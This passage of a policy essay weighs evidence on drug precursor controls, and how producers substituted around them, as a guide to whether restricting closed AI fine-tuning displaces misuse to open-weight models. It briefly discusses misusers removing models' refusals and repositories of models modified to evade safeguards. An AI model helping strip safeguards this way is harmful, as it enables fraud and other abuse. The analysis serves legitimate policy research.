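Each sign could have another explanation. Police may seize less because they search less, and Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on Reddit are not typical fentanyl users. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that weaker fentanyl doesn't prove that dealers are selling fewer bags. That is true, but a weaker bag is less likely to kill, so a fall in purity could save lives even if sales stayed the same.

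Researchers disagree about what happened to prices. Peter Reuter, another co-author, told EMS1 that there was little evidence of falling demand because prices had not gone down. According to Reason, Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues argued in 2024, citing data from North Carolina, that drugs were getting cheaper and that a real shortage would have made them more expensive. Both arguments depend on whether the price is measured per bag or per unit of fentanyl. If a bag still costs $10 but its purity falls from 25% to 11%, the buyer pays 2.3 times as much for the same amount of fentanyl. The price of a bag would have to fall by more than half to offset that increase.

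### The test by region

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) checked whether overdose deaths rose and fell with fentanyl purity in each part of the country. It used the same national purity figures as Vangelov and colleagues and divided the data into a period when purity doubled and one when it fell by more than half.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity fell from 24.7% to 11.2% (October 2023 to September 2024) |
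|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Deaths rose only in the West during the first period, although they should have risen more widely if purer fentanyl kills more people. In the Midwest, they fell by almost half while the drug apparently became twice as strong. Deaths in some states had peaked as early as 2021, long before any shortage.

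The critics also tested whether the original correlation between purity and deaths was good evidence of a causal link. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37, on a scale where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Dasgupta and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.63, between overdose deaths and consumer price inflation, which doesn't cause overdoses. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell afterwards, so they correlate whether or not one causes another.

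When the critics removed these shared trends, the link with inflation reversed. A weak link between purity and deaths remained in the national data, with each additional percentage point of purity associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people. If this estimate is right, the 13.5-point fall in purity in the second period would account for a drop of 0.35 monthly deaths per 100,000, or between a third and a half of the fall in deaths in each region. The critics put little trust in the estimate because the link was not statistically significant in either period on its own.

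They also found a serious problem with the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024, the DEA temporarily concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy. Some of the rise and fall in purity may therefore reflect changes in which samples the laboratories tested.

This problem weakens some of Vangelov and colleagues' evidence for a shortage, but also some of the critics' evidence against one, because street fentanyl may never have doubled in strength while deaths were falling. The critics' test also had only 15 months of data for the first period and 12 for the second, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test does show that the national purity series can't prove that a shortage caused the fall in deaths.

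Data on the drugs people take would be better evidence. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, a 2026 study, reports falling concentrations in the urine of people starting treatment. This supports the idea that street fentanyl became weaker, and it doesn't depend on the DEA's choice of samples. In British Columbia, where services test drugs that users bring in, deaths tended to rise with the strength of the fentanyl, though the link varied greatly between districts. Toronto fits this pattern less well, because opioid deaths there peaked around the start of 2021 but fentanyl stayed strong until early 2024.

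### Other reasons deaths may have fallen

The most obvious alternative explanations for the decline in overdoses are naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and better access to treatment. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the Sources of the Decline in US Drug Overdoses*, assessed two policies meant to reduce demand or the risk of death and thought neither was likely to have had a substantial effect. They thought two changes in supply may both have played a role. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so this assessment is not independent of it.

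Fewer people may be at risk of overdose. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. It also cites a 2022 model that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. That correct prediction deserves some weight, but there were many such predictions, and one of them was likely to get the year right.

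The pandemic may also have caused a temporary surge in overdose deaths. According to the Cato Institute, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal suggest that deaths are returning to their long-term trend. The surge may have killed many of the people at highest risk, which would leave fewer to die in the following years. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, likewise points to parallels with COVID and homicide. Some users have also started taking smaller amounts, or smoking fentanyl instead of injecting it.

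These explanations fit the states where deaths began to fall early better than they fit the period from October 2023, when the death rate fell by 44 to 49% in all four regions within a year. Populations age and habits change more gradually than that, and Dasgupta and colleagues themselves note that rapid drops are more often a sign of disrupted supply. A shortage probably contributed to the steep part of the decline, on top of causes that were already reducing deaths, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

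### Whether China caused the shortage

Even if supply fell, precursor controls may not have been the reason. Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and their governments agreed on a joint crackdown on suppliers. Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict some 55 more substances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The Chinese embassy says its government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

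But deaths had started to fall in mid-2023, months before the meeting. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the supply-shock paper, suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations with Washington were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted credit for any enforcement. China's formal controls on several fentanyl precursors came later, in September 2024 and July 2025.

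Enforcement also seems uneven. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company sold less of the controlled chemicals than before but could still sell them without much difficulty. Conflict among Mexican criminal groups could also have reduced supply. Liu calls the supply shock plausible but says it is not settled that China reduced American deaths. That seems right, since the evidence that Chinese controls caused a shortage is weaker than the evidence that a shortage occurred.

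If precursor controls caused the recent fall in overdose deaths, they have worked for longer than usual. Deaths were still falling in 2025, whereas most of the gains from the 1995 closure disappeared within 18 months. Partnership to End Addiction notes that the researchers can't explain why traffickers haven't yet found other suppliers. The long decline might mean these controls are unusually hard to get around, or that something else is keeping deaths down.

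### What a temporary drop prevents

A restriction can prevent a great deal of harm even if supply eventually recovers completely. Suppose hospitals admit 100 methamphetamine users a month. A restriction halves that to 50, and the number then climbs steadily back to 100 over 18 months, roughly as it did after the 1995 closure. The average reduction over the period is 25 a month:

admissions avoided = 25 × 18 = 450

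Without the restriction there would have been 1,800 admissions, so it prevented a quarter of them. Yet the offset measured at the end of the 18 months would be 1, which would wrongly suggest that the restriction had achieved nothing. The actual reduction in 1995 may have been larger, because Dobkin and Nicosia found that methamphetamine use had been rising before the closure, so even a return to the old level may have been below what use would otherwise have reached.

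About 25,000 fewer Americans died from synthetic opioids in 2024 than in 2023. If a shortage accounted for only a fifth of that difference, it prevented about 5,000 deaths that year. Vangelov gives a higher estimate in the University of Maryland's announcement by Driscoll (2026), *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, saying that even if producers find new sources of precursors, "tens of thousands of individuals are alive today" because of the disruption.

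Some of these people may die of an overdose later, but they have gained time, and some will use it to stop. However, users accustomed to weak fentanyl could be at greater risk if strong fentanyl suddenly returns. Regular opioid use builds up tolerance, and people without it are far more sensitive to the same concentration of fentanyl.

The magazine Filter argues that disruptions to drug supply usually lead to new harms that cancel or outweigh the early gains, and gives the Australian heroin shortage of 2000 as an example. Reuter told the magazine that a fair analysis of the shortage would show substantial benefits, even though methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards.

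## How drug producers found substitutes

A drug producer who loses access to a precursor can move to another country or switch to a chemical that the law doesn't cover. Small producers may give up and leave their customers to larger producers with better suppliers. If the drug still becomes scarce, its users may turn to another drug.

Several of these changes can happen at once. When Mexican producers replaced small American laboratories in the 2000s, methamphetamine production moved both abroad and to bigger organisations. A measure that prevents one kind of switching may do nothing about the others. For example, a government can add a substitute chemical to its list fairly easily, but it has little control over what a neighbouring country sells.

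### Cold medicine and the American retail laws

The 1989 federal law covered methamphetamine's two main precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, in bulk but not in tablets. Later laws closed that gap but left others. As Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, each law led producers to buy whatever was still unregulated. By 2004, many American laboratories relied on cold medicine from ordinary shops.

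Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer could buy. Most of the states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a log of purchasers. A federal law applied similar rules nationwide in 2006.

Because the states passed their laws at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that didn't. Suppose police in one state find 20 laboratories a month before its law and 10 a month afterwards, while in a state without a law the number falls from 20 to 15. The researchers would attribute a fall of 5 to the law, not 10, because the number also fell by 5 in the state without one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

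LAist's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S.* reports that seizures of meth laboratories fell by 55% in Missouri, 73% in Iowa and Kansas, and 88% in Nebraska. But the national decline had begun before most of the laws took effect, so the laws may not explain all of these drops. After adjusting for changes that all states shared, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%.

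Production capacity within a state fell by less, about 26%, because the laws had less effect on the largest laboratories. If the laws had no effect on those laboratories, which the data can't rule out, capacity fell by 17%. The true declines could also be somewhat larger. Some police departments used the new sales logs to visit people who bought a lot of cold medicine. If this helped police find a larger share of the laboratories, the number in operation fell by more than the number found.

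The laws seem to have had little effect on drug users. Estimates of the change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 a gram to a rise of $2.89, compared with an average price of $49, and none was statistically significant. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. The laws had no clear effect on drug arrests or on the share of hospital patients who tested positive for amphetamines. For workplace drug tests, the estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%.

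One reason is that small American laboratories made only a minority of the country's methamphetamine. Using seizure data, the DEA estimated that laboratories able to make less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of what Americans consumed in 2004. Seizures at the southwestern border, probably of Mexican imports, accounted for 53%. If the laws cut the small laboratories' output by 26%, they removed only about 9% of the national supply (0.26 × 0.35).

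Mexican producers could easily have filled a gap of that size. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%, although both figures also depend on how hard the police were looking.

The laws still did some good by curbing home laboratories, which produce toxic waste and can explode, but part of this gain was temporary. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013) summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to the report, laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then began to rise again, partly because of "smurfing", in which several people each buy a small, legal amount of medicine and pool it. This let producers keep using the same medicine instead of finding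 a substitute.

### What imports did to the price

In *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, Freylejer and Orr (2023) studied the same state and federal laws and estimated how much difference Mexican imports made.

The laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the United States, which fits a shift to methamphetamine imported from Mexico. Near the border, Mexican producers probably already had most of the market, so there were fewer local laboratories to close. Far from the border, imports were probably harder to get, so local producers could survive even with higher costs. The middle of the country had plenty of local laboratories and was close enough to Mexico for imports to replace them.

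Freylejer and Orr built a model of methamphetamine production and fitted it to data on laboratory seizures and prices, because researchers can't inspect an illegal laboratory's accounts or observe the United States without Mexican imports. Roughly, if many laboratories close while the price rises only a little, domestic production must have become much more expensive and buyers must have had another source.

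According to the model, the laws raised domestic production costs by 114 to 190%. A gram that had cost $20 to make would have cost $43 to $58. The table gives Giommoni and colleagues' summary of what happened to imports and prices.

| | Areas closest to the Mexican border | Areas farthest from the border |
|---|---|---|
| Imports' share of the market before the laws | about 60% | about 40% |
| Imports' share afterwards | 75–85% | 60–75% |
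| Estimated rise in price | 30–35% | 40–55% |

Prices rose less near the border, where imports were easier to get. Overall, Freylejer and Orr found that switching to Mexican methamphetamine cancelled 62 to 83% of the effect that the laws would otherwise have had on price. This share is the offset:

offset = (price rise without extra imports − price rise with them) / price rise without extra imports = 0.62 to 0.83

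For example, if the laws alone would have raised the price from $50 to $100, an offset of 0.62 means it rose to $69, and an offset of 0.83 means it rose to $58.50.

The initial effect here is only the model's estimate of what would have happened if buyers couldn't switch, so any error in the model also affects the estimated offset. Imports may have arrived so quickly that nobody ever paid the full $100. In the school canteen, by contrast, anyone could count the cans in the first week and again at the end of term.

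The model's estimate of a 30 to 55% price rise also seems to conflict with the study by Dobkin and colleagues, which found no rise. They compared states with one another, so they would have missed a rise that happened in every state at once, which is possible if Mexican producers were selling across the whole country. Alternatively, the model may overstate the rise, in which case imports cancelled nearly the whole effect and the offset was close to 1. Either way, most of the effect on price disappeared, even though the laws had closed more than a third of the laboratories.

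### Larger producers take over

In 2007 and 2008, Czech methamphetamine producers usually got medicines containing pseudoephedrine from local pharmacies. After the government began tightening the rules in 2009, producers turned mainly to neighbouring countries for them. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) reports that, as a result, organised crime groups became more involved over the next five years and industrial-style laboratories appeared in a market that small "kitchen" laboratories had dominated.

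The Czech rules changed gradually, so there was no single date on which to look for an effect. Petruželka and Barták therefore used a program to search monthly figures from 2004 to 2016 for sudden changes in the average, without giving it the dates of the rule changes. If the controls had worked, methamphetamine arrests and poisonings should have dropped at some point after 2009. But every sudden change the program found in methamphetamine arrests was an increase, and hospital cases of non-fatal poisoning rose in late 2013.

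The rise in 2013 probably had more to do with police making the drug market a priority that year. Arrests of foreign nationals for methamphetamine offences jumped in about June 2009, which would fit a shift to international groups. But the arrest records for 2009 were missing, and the researchers filled the gap with statistical estimates, so the jump may come from the estimates rather than from actual arrests. The study is good evidence that the rules failed to shrink the market, but weaker evidence that they caused organised crime to grow.

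Canada had a similar experience at the wholesale level. In January 2003, it began requiring licences for companies that produced or distributed ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. From July, unlicensed dealers had to declare the purpose of large purchases, and in January 2004 the government extended controls to essential chemicals. Hospital admissions related to methamphetamine didn't change after the first step. They rose by 20% after the second and 21% after the third, while admissions for cocaine, opioids and alcohol stayed the same.

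The usual explanation is that production passed from small operators to criminal organisations that were better at getting around the rules. That would explain why admissions didn't fall, but it would explain a rise only if the new producers also sold more of the drug or a stronger version. Giommoni and colleagues add that Mexican producers filled the gap Canada left in the American market, which would account for the higher purity there after the first two steps but not for the fall after the third.

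Restrictions don't always favour large producers. In Queensland, Australia, the number of small illegal laboratories increased after pharmacies began recording pseudoephedrine sales in 2005 in a shared electronic system that tracked buyers. Researchers suggest that producers changed their methods and that more methamphetamine was imported from Asia and elsewhere. The system may have inconvenienced some producers, but treatment admissions rose after its introduction.

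It is hard to say whether a few large producers are better or worse than many small ones. When a kitchen laboratory closes, its neighbours no longer face the risk of fires and toxic waste. But organised groups can supply more people and are probably harder to put out of business by restricting pharmacy sales.

### Sodium permanganate

Cocaine producers appear to have found substitution much harder. The 1989 American law restricted potassium permanganate, which is essential to making cocaine, and cocaine became scarcer for a year or two. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged, and the United States regulated it in 2006.

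Past-year cocaine use fell by about a third, past-month use by 29%, and cocaine seizures by 22%. Neither use nor seizures had recovered much five to eight years later. The market should have recovered long before then if cocaine producers could have switched to another chemical as easily as methamphetamine producers switched to another country.

Giommoni and colleagues think cocaine producers have less room to adapt. If they are right, the 2006 rule is an example of a government catching up with producers, because it restricted the substitute they had found and they had no other that worked as well.

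The dates don't quite fit this account. The effect of the 1989 law wore off by about 1991, roughly a decade before exports of sodium permanganate surged. Producers must have recovered the first time by some other means, perhaps by finding new suppliers of potassium permanganate outside the United States. The 2006 rule did nothing to stop them from doing so again. Some other American controls on cocaine chemicals also worked less well. A 1992 rule on two acids reduced seizures by 29% but had no effect on price or purity, and a 1995 rule on a solvent raised the price by 25% but had no effect on seizures or purity.

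Colombia shifted from destroying coca crops to disrupting cocaine production and trafficking at about the same time as the 2006 rule, and that shift could also explain much of the fall. The case supports restricting a substitute once producers start using it, but it is much weaker evidence that the restriction cut cocaine use by a third.

A government can also restrict a substitute before anyone needs it. In 2005, the United States extended its controls on a chemical used to make heroin to mixtures containing it, and the price, purity and seizures of heroin did not change. Giommoni and colleagues class the rule as ineffective because heroin producers were using the pure chemical, but they point out that the mixtures could have become a fallback. If the rule prevented that, it worked, but a study comparing heroin prices before and after 2005 would not show it, because the harm it prevented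 had not yet begun.

### Newer precursors

The studies in the review cover rules that took effect no later than 2010, and the chemical industry has since given drug producers more options. Some now buy "pre-precursors", chemicals they can turn into precursors themselves. Others buy "designer precursors", which chemists create to fall outside the law.

A designer precursor often has no lawful use, so a government can ban it with little harm to anyone else, but chemists may already be working on a replacement. Many pre-precursors, however, have ordinary industrial buyers whom a ban would harm.

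The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) tracks such changes through police and customs seizures. According to the 2026 data in UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, between 2014 and 2021 traffickers relied increasingly on chemicals related to P-2-P, an alternative to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Some of these chemicals then came under international control. After 2022, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024.

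So producers may not need to keep finding new chemicals. They can return to an old one, despite decades of controls, if they find a new source for it. But the worldwide figure calls for some caution. P-2-P chemicals still dominate in Mexico and Europe, while ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are more common in Africa and in East and South-East Asia, so a few large seizures in Asia could change the global proportions even if no producer had switched.

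Other UNODC figures show that counting only the restricted input can be misleading. Between 2014 and 2024, the amount of methamphetamine precursors that authorities reported intercepting fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%, while seizures of methamphetamine itself tripled. Production had shifted to larger laboratories and to countries with weaker controls. Countries had also narrowed their definition of a laboratory, which lowered the number they counted as dismantled.

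Mexico's recent controls raise the same difficulty. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, finds that tighter monitoring of precursors and ports coincided with a drop in observed shipments. It warns that traffickers can respond with false labels, other routes and bribes. Shipments with convincing false labels wouldn't be observed, so the drop could mean that fewer precursors are arriving or that smugglers have become better at hiding them.

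### Whether users changed drugs

Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence that precursor controls led users to take up other drugs. This is unsurprising for many of the controls. After the American retail laws, for example, methamphetamine was as easy to get as before, so its users had no reason to switch. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant rise in hospital patients testing positive for opioids, cocaine or marijuana.

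The large shortages are a better test. When methamphetamine became scarce in California in 1995, hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana didn't change. The review's table shows a slight increase in alcohol admissions and an increase in marijuana arrests. Some people may have switched, although marijuana arrests may also have risen because police were making half as many methamphetamine arrests and had more time. Any move to harder drugs must have been small, or it would have shown up in the admissions.

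Users have switched drugs after other kinds of restriction. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a 2026 paper on deaths in the United Kingdom, examines bans on new synthetic drugs, many of which people had used in place of older drugs. After the ban on new stimulants, users appear to have returned to older drugs, particularly cocaine, and deaths in which cocaine was detected rose sharply. Many German users also went back to older drugs after a similar law in 2016. Some of the stimulants banned in the UK may have been less dangerous than cocaine, in which case the UK ban left users who switched to cocaine worse off.

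These laws were permanent and banned drugs rather than precursors. A methamphetamine user facing a shortage of a few months might wait, use less or pay more, but a long shortage could lead them to switch drugs. Methamphetamine use rose after Australia's heroin shortage, so the absence of switching in the precursor studies doesn't establish a general rule.

### The lasting cost to buyers of cold medicine

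Blemings and Cunningham (2024) argue in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* that the benefits of precursor controls probably outweighed the burdens at first, but shrank as producers adapted. (This is Scott Cunningham, not the James Cunningham whose team wrote many of the studies they review.) The rules for buyers of cold medicine stayed in place, so people with a blocked nose still have to queue at the pharmacy counter and show identification. Over the long run, this inconvenience may have offset much of the early gain.

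In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, a restriction prevents $100 million of harm in its first year, and the benefit halves every year after that as producers adapt. The restriction also costs lawful buyers $20 million a year in time and trouble.

| Years in force | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $175 million | $60 million | $115 million |
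| 5 | $194 million | $100 million | $94 million |
| 10 | $200 million | $200 million | about zero |

The restriction was a good idea, but repealing it after three years would have been better than keeping it. An evaluation of only the first year would have found benefits five times the costs, with no sign that the restriction should later be repealed.

Dobkin and colleagues noted that nobody had fully measured the burden on shops and customers, and hoped to do so later. Without that measurement, it is impossible to say whether or when the burden outweighed the benefits. Blemings and Cunningham say only that the burden "may have closed the gap".

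New Zealand also restricted cold medicine, and the price of methamphetamine there has since fallen. *Pseudoregulation*, an opinion piece from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, puts the drop at more than 40% since 2009, while prices in general rose by 38%. After inflation, methamphetamine costs less than half what it did in 2009. The think tank concludes that the restriction had at most a small, temporary effect on supply.

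A falling price alone doesn't prove this, because methamphetamine might have become even cheaper without the restriction. A better clue is that the price rose when New Zealand closed its borders during the pandemic, then soon returned to normal. This suggests the country gets much of its methamphetamine from abroad, where its rules on cold medicine have no effect.

Even so, repealing such rules might bring back some of the fires and toxic waste if the rules still discourage people from making methamphetamine at home. If the rules no longer make the drug scarcer, they mostly benefit the neighbours of people who would otherwise make it at home, while burdening everyone who catches a cold.

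## How far the drug evidence applies to AI models

Precursor controls and fine-tuning restrictions have similar aims, but ephedrine and model weights are very different. Some of the differences suggest that AI misuse will move more easily than drug production did, while others suggest it will move less easily.

### What researchers have compared AI with

Researchers have more often compared AI with nuclear technology, encryption or chemical weapons than with illegal drugs. Anderljung and Hazell come close to the drug case by citing controls on chemical-weapon precursors as a precedent for restricting AI capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares identity checks on AI customers to the rules for hazardous biological materials, which researchers can obtain only by justifying their need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks for lessons in the Chemical Weapons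 Convention, which sorts chemicals into schedules by risk, but notes that people can copy model weights without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material.

For that reason, others think encryption is the better comparison. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that AI and encryption both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than objects, and have many lawful uses. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Of the four, only encryption lacked physical assets that a government could control, and American export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading. Vermeer warned policymakers against relying on control of software or model weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wrote that open weights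 "resemble encryption more than centrifuges".

The provider of a closed fine-tuning service can refuse a customer, just as a chemical wholesaler can. The refused customer can then switch to open weights, which are more like encryption software because people can copy them without a supplier's approval. Drug producers had no such option, because the substitutes they turned to, such as cold medicine or chemicals from a foreign supplier, were still physical goods that someone had to make, move and pay for.

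### One download instead of monthly deliveries

Making methamphetamine uses up ephedrine, so a producer has to buy more for every batch, and each purchase gives a wholesaler or customs officer another chance to stop it. Suppose a producer buys once a month and each purchase has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of getting through a year without a failure is:

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

Someone who wants an open-weight model needs to obtain it only once, so at the same risk they would have a 90% chance of success. But downloading one is legal, and the risk is close to zero. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" after release.

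The training also has to work only once. A trafficker whose supply stops is soon out of business, but a fraudster who has trained a model to write convincing messages can use it for years. If the first attempt goes badly, they can try again with the same file. They can also share the trained model, so one training run can serve thousands of other people. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and found a growing number of models modified to get around safeguards.

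These differences make displacement much more likely, and more likely to last. Only a customer of a closed service is in a position like the trafficker's, because they must return to the provider every time they use the model.

Some misusers still need fresh supplies of something besides the model they already have. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an influence campaign on social media needs authentic-looking accounts, which platforms can close. A hacker may need newer models as defenders fix the flaws that older ones can find. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that material barriers to production remain. In such cases, the input most like a drug precursor may not be the AI model.

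### Prices and customers

Precursor controls work mainly by raising prices. Giommoni explains that a control is likely to disrupt production until producers adapt, which makes the drug scarcer and more expensive, so people use less of it. Prices rise across the whole market, so the control affects even users whose drugs were made without the restricted chemical.

When a provider refuses to fine-tune a model for one fraudster, the price other fraudsters pay for their models doesn't rise. The refusal affects only that person and anyone it discourages from applying. A fine-tuning restriction is therefore likely to have a smaller initial effect than a successful precursor control.

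However, the same difference should also reduce displacement. After a drug producer closes, customers still want the drug, and a higher price rewards whoever supplies it. Mexican producers gained in this way from the American retail laws. Fraud victims aren't customers, so a scammer who gives up because of a restriction leaves no unmet demand for someone else to fill. This applies less to misusers who have paying customers, for example those who make sexual images to order.

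The lack of a price also makes displacement much harder to detect. When methamphetamine became scarce in California in 1995, researchers could tell from its price when the shortage began and ended. No comparable figure shows whether fraudsters are short of models. Companies publish what they charge to run or train an open-weight model, but lawful customers presumably account for nearly all the demand, so an influx of fraudsters turned away from closed models wouldn't change those prices.

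### Professionals and beginners

Large-scale drug producers are experienced, and avoiding the authorities is part of their work. People who might misuse AI range from teenagers who have never trained a model to government hacking units. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* treats malicious users as having different costs and benefits, so as fine-tuning gets cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for more of them. A restriction that makes fine-tuning harder should make it worthwhile for fewer of them.

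Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a closed fine-tuning service if they could. For 800 beginners, the misuse is worth $300 each, but learning to train an open-weight model would take time and effort they value at $500. The other 200 already have the skills, so the misuse is worth $5,000 to each of them and switching takes only $50 worth of effort. If the provider refuses them all, the beginners give up and the skilled people switch, so only a fifth of the misusers move to open-weight models. Nearly all professional drug producers would be like the skilled group.

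Variation in skill therefore tends to reduce displacement, but a single upload can undo this effect. If someone uploads a ready-made model that does the job, and the beginners' cost of switching falls from $500 to $100, all 800 will switch too. A skilled drug producer can't do the same for amateurs by posting a recipe online, because it is of little use without the chemicals.

### Substitutes that improve by themselves

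A drug producer who loses a chemical has to look for another supplier or recipe, which takes time and money. A user who is refused fine-tuning on a closed model can wait, because developers release better open-weight models every few months. These releases push displacement up over time, so a restriction can lose its effect even if no misuser tries to get around it.

How quickly this happens depends on whether the provider updates the restriction. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match the best closed model. If the provider withholds fine-tuning on only one model, after six months the restriction deters only people who find switching inconvenient. If it withholds fine-tuning on each new model at release, some abilities are always out of reach, but each one still becomes available six months later.

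### Three conditions for an effective control

None of these differences affects the basic logic of controlling an input. In their review of precursor laws, Giommoni and colleagues found that the successful controls had one thing in common: they removed a critical ingredient. Together with the reasons why other controls failed and the long-lasting effect of the 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, this suggests three conditions:

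1. A control works when it removes an input that producers need and can't easily replace.
2. It fails when the serious producers don't use that input.
3. It lasts longer when it also covers the substitute.

Two phases of the same American law show how much the choice of input matters. In October 1996, the government tightened the rules on combination medicines containing ephedrine. Methamphetamine prices, purity, arrests and hospital admissions showed no useful change, possibly because large producers made little use of these medicines. A year later, the government extended the rules to products containing pseudoephedrine. Hospital admissions then fell by 53% in California, 25% in Arizona and 77% in Nevada, but began to rise again after another year. The exact sizes of these falls are doubtful, because James Cunningham's team, which estimated them, also found a 60% fall in arrests in California,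 while another study put the immediate fall at 17%. Both found that the second phase had an effect.

Fraudsters don't need closed fine-tuning and can easily replace it, because they can prompt a current model or train an open one. Closed fine-tuning is most likely to be needed and hard to replace when someone wants to remove the refusals from a model that is well ahead of the open ones, and only if they can't get the same answers by prompting. Even then, this lasts for months rather than years. For toxins, Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside AI probably matter more than restrictions on the models. They suggest, for example, that companies that make chemicals to order should screen what customers ask for. The drug evidence supports them here, because chemicals, unlike open models, can't be downloaded.

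There is little direct evidence on whether serious misusers use open-weight models. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found hackers exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing and other crimes. Limits on closed fine-tuning would do nothing to stop these people. But some of them may be using open models because closed providers screen their customers, so their crimes don't show that the limits, like the 1996 rules on combination medicines, are aimed at the wrong target. Whether they are depends on what these criminals would use if the screening stopped.

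Open-weight models, the substitute for closed ones, are mostly uncontrolled. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a US export rule published in January 2025 was the first to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models. But *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The 1989 drug law similarly restricted bulk ephedrine but not tablets, which producers then bought. The government withdrew the export rule in May 2025. MacCarthy complains that the government's more recent review of AI risks also leaves out open-weight models, and thinks this is partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

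A provider trying to stop misuse can at least control substitutes that use its own models. After OpenAI turned new customers away, a Microsoft service still let some organisations train GPT-4o. Ending that access would have been much easier than restricting access to Chinese open-weight models.

### Whether such different goods can be compared

Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that an analogy can be useful without a close similarity, because it can supply concepts and show which policies won't work in the new setting and why. The paper reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz is responding to critics who point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect. By this standard, the comparison with drugs can be useful even though chemicals and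 software are very different, and the fact that people can copy weights is one of its useful results.

Jonathan Caulkins, the drug-policy researcher who doubted the largest cocaine results, finds that bans on drugs, gambling and counterfeit goods create large illegal markets, while a ban on surrogate pregnancy leads people to use legal services in other jurisdictions (Caulkins 2025). Customers who are refused fine-tuning are more like would-be parents than drug producers, because another supplier will legally give them what they want. This is another reason to expect more displacement than in the drug cases.

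The objection is valid against anyone who applies the drug figures directly to AI models. Giommoni and colleagues warned against assuming that their findings apply even to fentanyl. There is far less reason to assume that a fine-tuning restriction has a 14 in 37 chance of success, or that open-weight models will cancel 62 to 83% of its effect because Mexican imports cancelled that much of the effect of American methamphetamine laws.

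The designs of the drug studies apply to AI models better than their results do. Researchers could compare AI providers the way drug researchers compared states that changed their laws at different times, since OpenAI turned away new fine-tuning customers while Google kept accepting them. As a control, they could use a type of misuse that doesn't benefit from fine-tuning, just as drug researchers used a drug that the law shouldn't have affected.

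A harder problem is that the first condition can become circular. Researchers can call an ingredient critical if supply falls after a control, and conclude that producers had a replacement if it doesn't. For the condition to predict anything, they have to judge how replaceable an input is before the restriction takes effect. This was very difficult for cocaine because researchers couldn't have Colombian laboratories try working without permanganate. It is much easier for AI, because a tester can take a training file that a closed provider would reject, train an open-weight model on it under controlled conditions, and measure how well the resulting model does the same job.

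## What people do when a closed model is refused to them

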